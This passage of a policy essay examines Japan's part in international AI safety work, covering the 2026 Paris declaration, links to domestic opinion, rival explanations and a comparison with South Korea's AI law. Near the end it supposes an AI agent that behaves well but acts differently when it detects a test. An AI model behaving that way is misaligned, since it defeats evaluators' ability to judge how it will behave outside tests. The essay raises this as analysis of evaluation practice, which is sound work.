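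Japan's clearest statement on the subject came on 9 November, when Prime Minister Takaichi joined a meeting hosted by France online. She named cyberattacks and loss of control as new security challenges from advanced AI and repeated the plan to host a summit, according to *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). She had raised the problem of control a decade earlier, when she proposed controllability in Takamatsu.

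Reports conflict on whether Japan signed the meeting's declaration, most likely because it joined after the first list of signatories came out. Ziegler (2026) wrote in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, an article for a German site about Japan, that Takaichi did not sign. The first list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), also lacks Japan, but a note beside it invites further governments to join. Japan is on the longer list published a day later in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). That list has nine governments, including Britain, Canada and France but not the United States or South Korea, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

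The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with attention to "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". They also promised to share warnings about incidents, provide safe channels for whistleblowers, and comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Developers committed to being able to restrict, pause or shut down their own models, even during training. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration lacks means of enforcement. The complaint seems fair in Japan's case, since Japan AISI cannot punish anyone and the AI Promotion Act has no penalties.

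A company's ability to pause its own model is very different from a general pause in development or a ban on superintelligence. The Paris declaration and the governance section of Japan's July plan propose neither such a pause nor a ban. The government is trying to speed up the use of AI while seeking cooperation on its dangers. A government council has begun work on easing rules that hinder AI and autonomous driving, with recommendations due around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*. In late November the government was also preparing to announce that it wants to be the next AI nation after the United States and China, according to *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026).

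Japan's recent position is therefore roughly to cooperate on the risks while continuing to develop AI. Most of the governments that signed in Paris hold much the same position, so it does not need a specifically Japanese explanation. It will still seem half-hearted to anyone who expects a country that fears loss of control to ask for a halt.

### Whether public opinion drives policy at home

Japan's AI policy did not match public opinion. Almost 70% of respondents to a 2023 poll wanted stricter regulation of AI development, but in 2025 parliament passed a law without penalties. The poll was two years old by then, and its question did not mention fines. Still, nobody has produced a poll in which the public asked for lighter rules on AI safety.

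The Cabinet Office's overview of the AI Promotion Act cites two problems as background to the law. Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many people were anxious about it. Officials hoped that visible action on the risks would make people more willing to use the technology. This is nearly the reverse of the popular claim that the government can worry less about AI because the public is relaxed about it.

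Consultations show a more limited influence. In early 2024 the Agency for Cultural Affairs received about 25,000 comments on a draft document about AI and copyright, many of them from worried artists. The final version explained more carefully when AI training might break existing law, but the government did not change the law. In January 2026 the government finished consulting on a generative AI code covering intellectual property and transparency, which Hogan Lovells expected to be non-binding too. Organised complaints seem to have affected which subjects the guidance covers but not its legal force.

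People who want regulation may not want it enough to let it decide their vote. In February 2026, Takaichi's coalition won a general election after promising, by Hogan Lovells' reading of the campaign speeches, to make Japan the easiest place to develop and use AI. The result shows that the government could take this position without losing power, but voters had many other concerns, so it does not show that they approved.

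The Japanese government can push a technology even when the public is uncomfortable with it. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation pointed out that the government also kept promoting an earlier digital policy, the My Number national identity card, despite persistent public criticism. The foundation gave fake sexual images of real people as an example where public opinion might have more effect. South Korea, China and Singapore punish people who make or spread them, and proposals in the Diet suggest that Japan may follow. The victims are easy to identify and hardly anyone defends the practice, whereas people worried about losing control of AI cannot yet point to a victim.

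The ruling party has pressed for stricter rules on AI in general. In May 2026 the Liberal Democratic Party asked the Cabinet Office to consider penalties for companies that act in bad faith and ignore official requests under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act, which covers investigations and advice. The party argued that in an emergency Japan must not know less than the United States, Europe and China, whose governments have broader powers to demand information. It did not mention opinion polls. In July the Cabinet Office promised to keep reviewing the Act but did not commit to penalties.

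These tests are still consistent with a weak link between public attitudes and Japan's part in international AI safety work. Attitudes may limit what the government can do, so that large protests against AI would force it to act differently. Within those limits, officials and politicians seem to have made their decisions for other reasons.

### Four other explanations for Japan's conduct abroad

The most obvious explanation other than culture is Japan's alliance with the United States. It explains some of the timing, since Habuka named the American retreat from regulation as one reason Japan dropped its plans for a stricter law. The two countries' AI institutes exchange views on evaluation and standards. A week after the Paris meeting, Japan, the United States, Britain and others were preparing to work together on AI supply chain security, according to *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost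 AI Supply Chain Security* (2026).

Japan does not always follow the United States, its ally. It signed the declaration of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, which the United States refused to sign, and it apparently did the same in November 2026. The alliance may influence what Japan avoids, such as binding rules that would burden American companies, more than what it proposes.

Dependence on foreign models better explains the change in 2026. The most capable systems belong to American companies, so the Japanese government cannot inspect them or decide when to release them. If one of these systems can break into Japanese banks, Japan needs early warning, access for its own defenders and some say in the safety tests, and international cooperation offers all three. The Second AI Basic Plan states that Japan must avoid excessive dependence on any one country or company. Japan AISI's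 memorandum with Anthropic is one way to build a closer relationship with a developer that Japan does not control.

This explanation does not easily account for Japan's earlier record, because in 2016 there were no such models to depend on. Dependence could also make a government afraid to criticise a developer, which might respond by offering the country less access. Japan's conduct in 2026 suggests that its need for information has so far outweighed that fear.

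A third possibility is that Japan wants rules under which its companies can sell robots and other machines. A country that writes an international standard can make sure its own products already meet it. The government wants to lead in setting standards for autonomous driving, and Japan AISI set up a group of experts to develop a "winning scenario for Japan" in AI certification. The group focused on teams of people and machines, which is close to what robot makers need. Commercial interest explains much of Japan's technical work. It explains the Hiroshima AI Process less well, because the Process deals mainly with general-purpose models, an area where Japanese companies are weak.

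Japan has long used soft law. Ministries consult companies, write guidance and expect most of them to follow it, turning to penalties when that fails. The seven Japanese companies that promptly volunteered for the OECD's scheme followed this pattern. Japan's reliance on soft law explains the form of almost everything it has proposed since 2016, but not the subjects it chose. There are also exceptions at home, such as the binding rules for driverless buses.

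The table is a rough judgement of how well each explanation fits four parts of the record.

| Explanation | Control principles in 2016 | Voluntary rules throughout | Turn to frontier AI in 2026 | Signing in Paris without the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease with robots | Poorly | Partly | Poorly | No clear prediction |
| US alliance | No clear prediction | Partly | Partly | Poorly |
| Dependence on foreign models | Poorly | No clear prediction | Well | Well |
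| Robot industry | Partly | Partly | Poorly | No clear prediction |
| Habit of soft law | No clear prediction | Well | No clear prediction | Partly |

Dependence and soft law together explain most of Japan's part in international AI safety work, though no single explanation covers all of it. Ease with robots explains the least, and it adds little once the other two are taken into account.

Soft law may itself be partly cultural, in line with CSIS's report. But a country could easily have a culture in which companies cooperate with ministries without having one in which people feel that objects have spirits. So even if culture helps explain Japan's use of soft law, that doesn't show that attitudes to robots do.

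Some of the continuity that writers attribute to Japan as a whole might also come from one politician's long interest in the subject. Takaichi chaired the 2016 meeting and leads the government that now wants a summit.

### South Korea

South Korea is the most useful comparison because it shares many of the supposed causes. Its population is ageing even faster than Japan's. Its factories had about 1,000 industrial robots per 10,000 workers in 2023, more than twice Japan's rate. It has a Buddhist tradition, an alliance with the United States and large companies that want to sell robots. In Pew's 2025 survey, South Koreans were also less worried about AI than the Japanese and trusted their government more to regulate it.

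South Korea regulates AI more strictly than Japan, the opposite of what we would expect if ease with AI led to light regulation. Its parliament passed a general AI law in December 2024, which took effect in January 2026. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with certain kinds of AI and must label AI-generated content. Those that supply "high-impact" AI, for example in health care or hiring, must manage its risks and have people oversee it. Developers of the largest models have extra safety duties.

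The fines are small, at up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for offences such as failing to inform users or ignoring an order to correct a violation. The government also promised not to impose them for at least the first year. Such a fine would have little effect on a large company, though the publicity might. Much of the law promotes the AI industry, as Japan's does, so the two countries' approaches are closer to each other than either is to the European Union's.

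The alliance, the robot industry and the shortage of workers cannot by themselves explain the difference between Japan and South Korea, because they apply equally to both countries. The way each country makes laws is a better candidate. South Korea's law combined 19 separate bills, most of them from individual members of parliament, who propose a great many laws there. In Japan, ministries draft most of the bills that pass, after consulting the companies affected. This process favours rules that companies have already accepted.

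Greater trust in regulators might also have made a Korean law easier to pass, in which case the attitudes that mattered would be those to government rather than to machines. Two countries are too few to decide between these possibilities, but they do show that an ageing Asian democracy with many robots and a relatively unworried public can adopt a law with penalties.

The comparison between Japan and South Korea is less clear abroad. South Korea has also led through soft law, hosting an AI summit in 2024 at which major developers made voluntary safety commitments. Two years later in Paris, Japan was on the list of signatories and South Korea was not, so the country with the stricter domestic law was less active abroad on that occasion. Domestic regulation is a poor guide to international conduct, which weakens the fourth link in the cultural argument, whatever caused either country's law.

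### Ways attitudes could still matter

Attitudes could affect which risks Japan puts on the agenda, an influence that a comparison of laws would not reveal. Japan AISI's official definition of AI safety gives some support to Yamakawa's view that a culture of coexistence with AI has helped to keep Japan passive on existential risk. The definition covers fairness, privacy, security, transparency and the reduction of physical, psychological and economic risks, but it does not mention AI escaping human control, which is one of the British institute's main research areas.

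However, control of AI was on Japan's list in 2016, in the Hiroshima code in 2023 and in Takaichi's speech in November 2026. A culture that made the subject hard to raise should have kept it out of at least one of these. Japan lacks a large group of full-time specialists in the subject, and the plan to expand Japan AISI could help show whether this shortage or culture better explains the lack of work. If the institute reaches 200 people and still does little work on loss of control, the cultural explanation will look stronger. If it takes up the subject as soon as it can hire the staff, the shortage of specialists was probably the reason.

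Attitudes might also make voluntary rules easier to maintain. The confidence in robots' good behaviour that Kitano described could have this effect, but the polls and the Japan Robot Association's complaints about the public are evidence against this explanation. Indifference is a more likely cause, because people without strong feelings about AI leave the details to ministries and companies. This would still be an effect of attitudes on policy, though unrelated to affection for machines, and it could end quickly once more people use AI or a serious accident occurs.

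A reputation for being at ease with AI could help Japan in diplomacy even if it is false. Developing countries sometimes suspect that rich countries talk about safety to keep the technology for themselves. A government that openly wants more AI is harder to accuse of this. Japan can present safety as a way to help people adopt AI. The Cabinet Office's plan offers South-East Asia and the wider Global South help with training, infrastructure and models in their own languages. Japan is also on good terms with both Washington and Brussels. In October it agreed to start a high-level dialogue on AI with Germany, according to News On Japan's *Japan and Germany Agree to Launch New AI Dialogue Framework*.

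The size of the Friends Group fits this account, but it also fits more practical explanations. Japan gives a lot of development aid, asks for nothing binding and has no AI company that dominates foreign markets. China's absence from the Paris list also shows that broad acceptance may not include the countries that matter most. If Japan succeeds in becoming the third AI power, other governments may start to see it as a competitor rather than a go-between. Researchers could ask diplomats from member countries why their governments joined. The cultural explanation would gain support if the diplomats mentioned Japan's attitude to machines more often than its money or its undemanding terms.

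The last possibility is that countries use the same words for different things. In the European Union, "human-centred" AI tends to mean AI that respects people's rights and remains under their oversight. Japanese officials also use the phrase this way, but they often add the idea of people and AI working together, with AI making up for labour shortages. A care robot that lets an old woman stay in her home could be human-centred in this second sense, even if making most decisions alone leaves it doubtful that the robot meets the first.

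"Safety" has a similar range of meanings. Japanese officials often pair *anzen*, safety in the technical sense, with *anshin*, the peace of mind that Asama distinguished from it. Suppose an AI agent does its job perfectly, upsets nobody and leaks no data, but behaves differently when it detects a test. An evaluator looking for harm to users might pass it, but one looking for early signs of lost control would be alarmed, because its good behaviour in tests no longer shows how it will behave elsewhere. Japan AISI's definition might still cover this problem, since it requires that people can verify how a system works, but it does not direct anyone to look for such behaviour.

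Such differences are easy to exaggerate. Japan AISI has noted that the scope of AI safety varies by country and that the United States has extended it to national security, so Japan's version is one of several. In Paris, nine governments agreed on a sentence about misalignment and loss of control. The network's joint exercises could show whether they also agree in practice. If each institute reviewed the same transcripts from an AI agent and explained which actions it considered unsafe, their disagreements would reveal more about national ideas of safety than comparing official definitions does.
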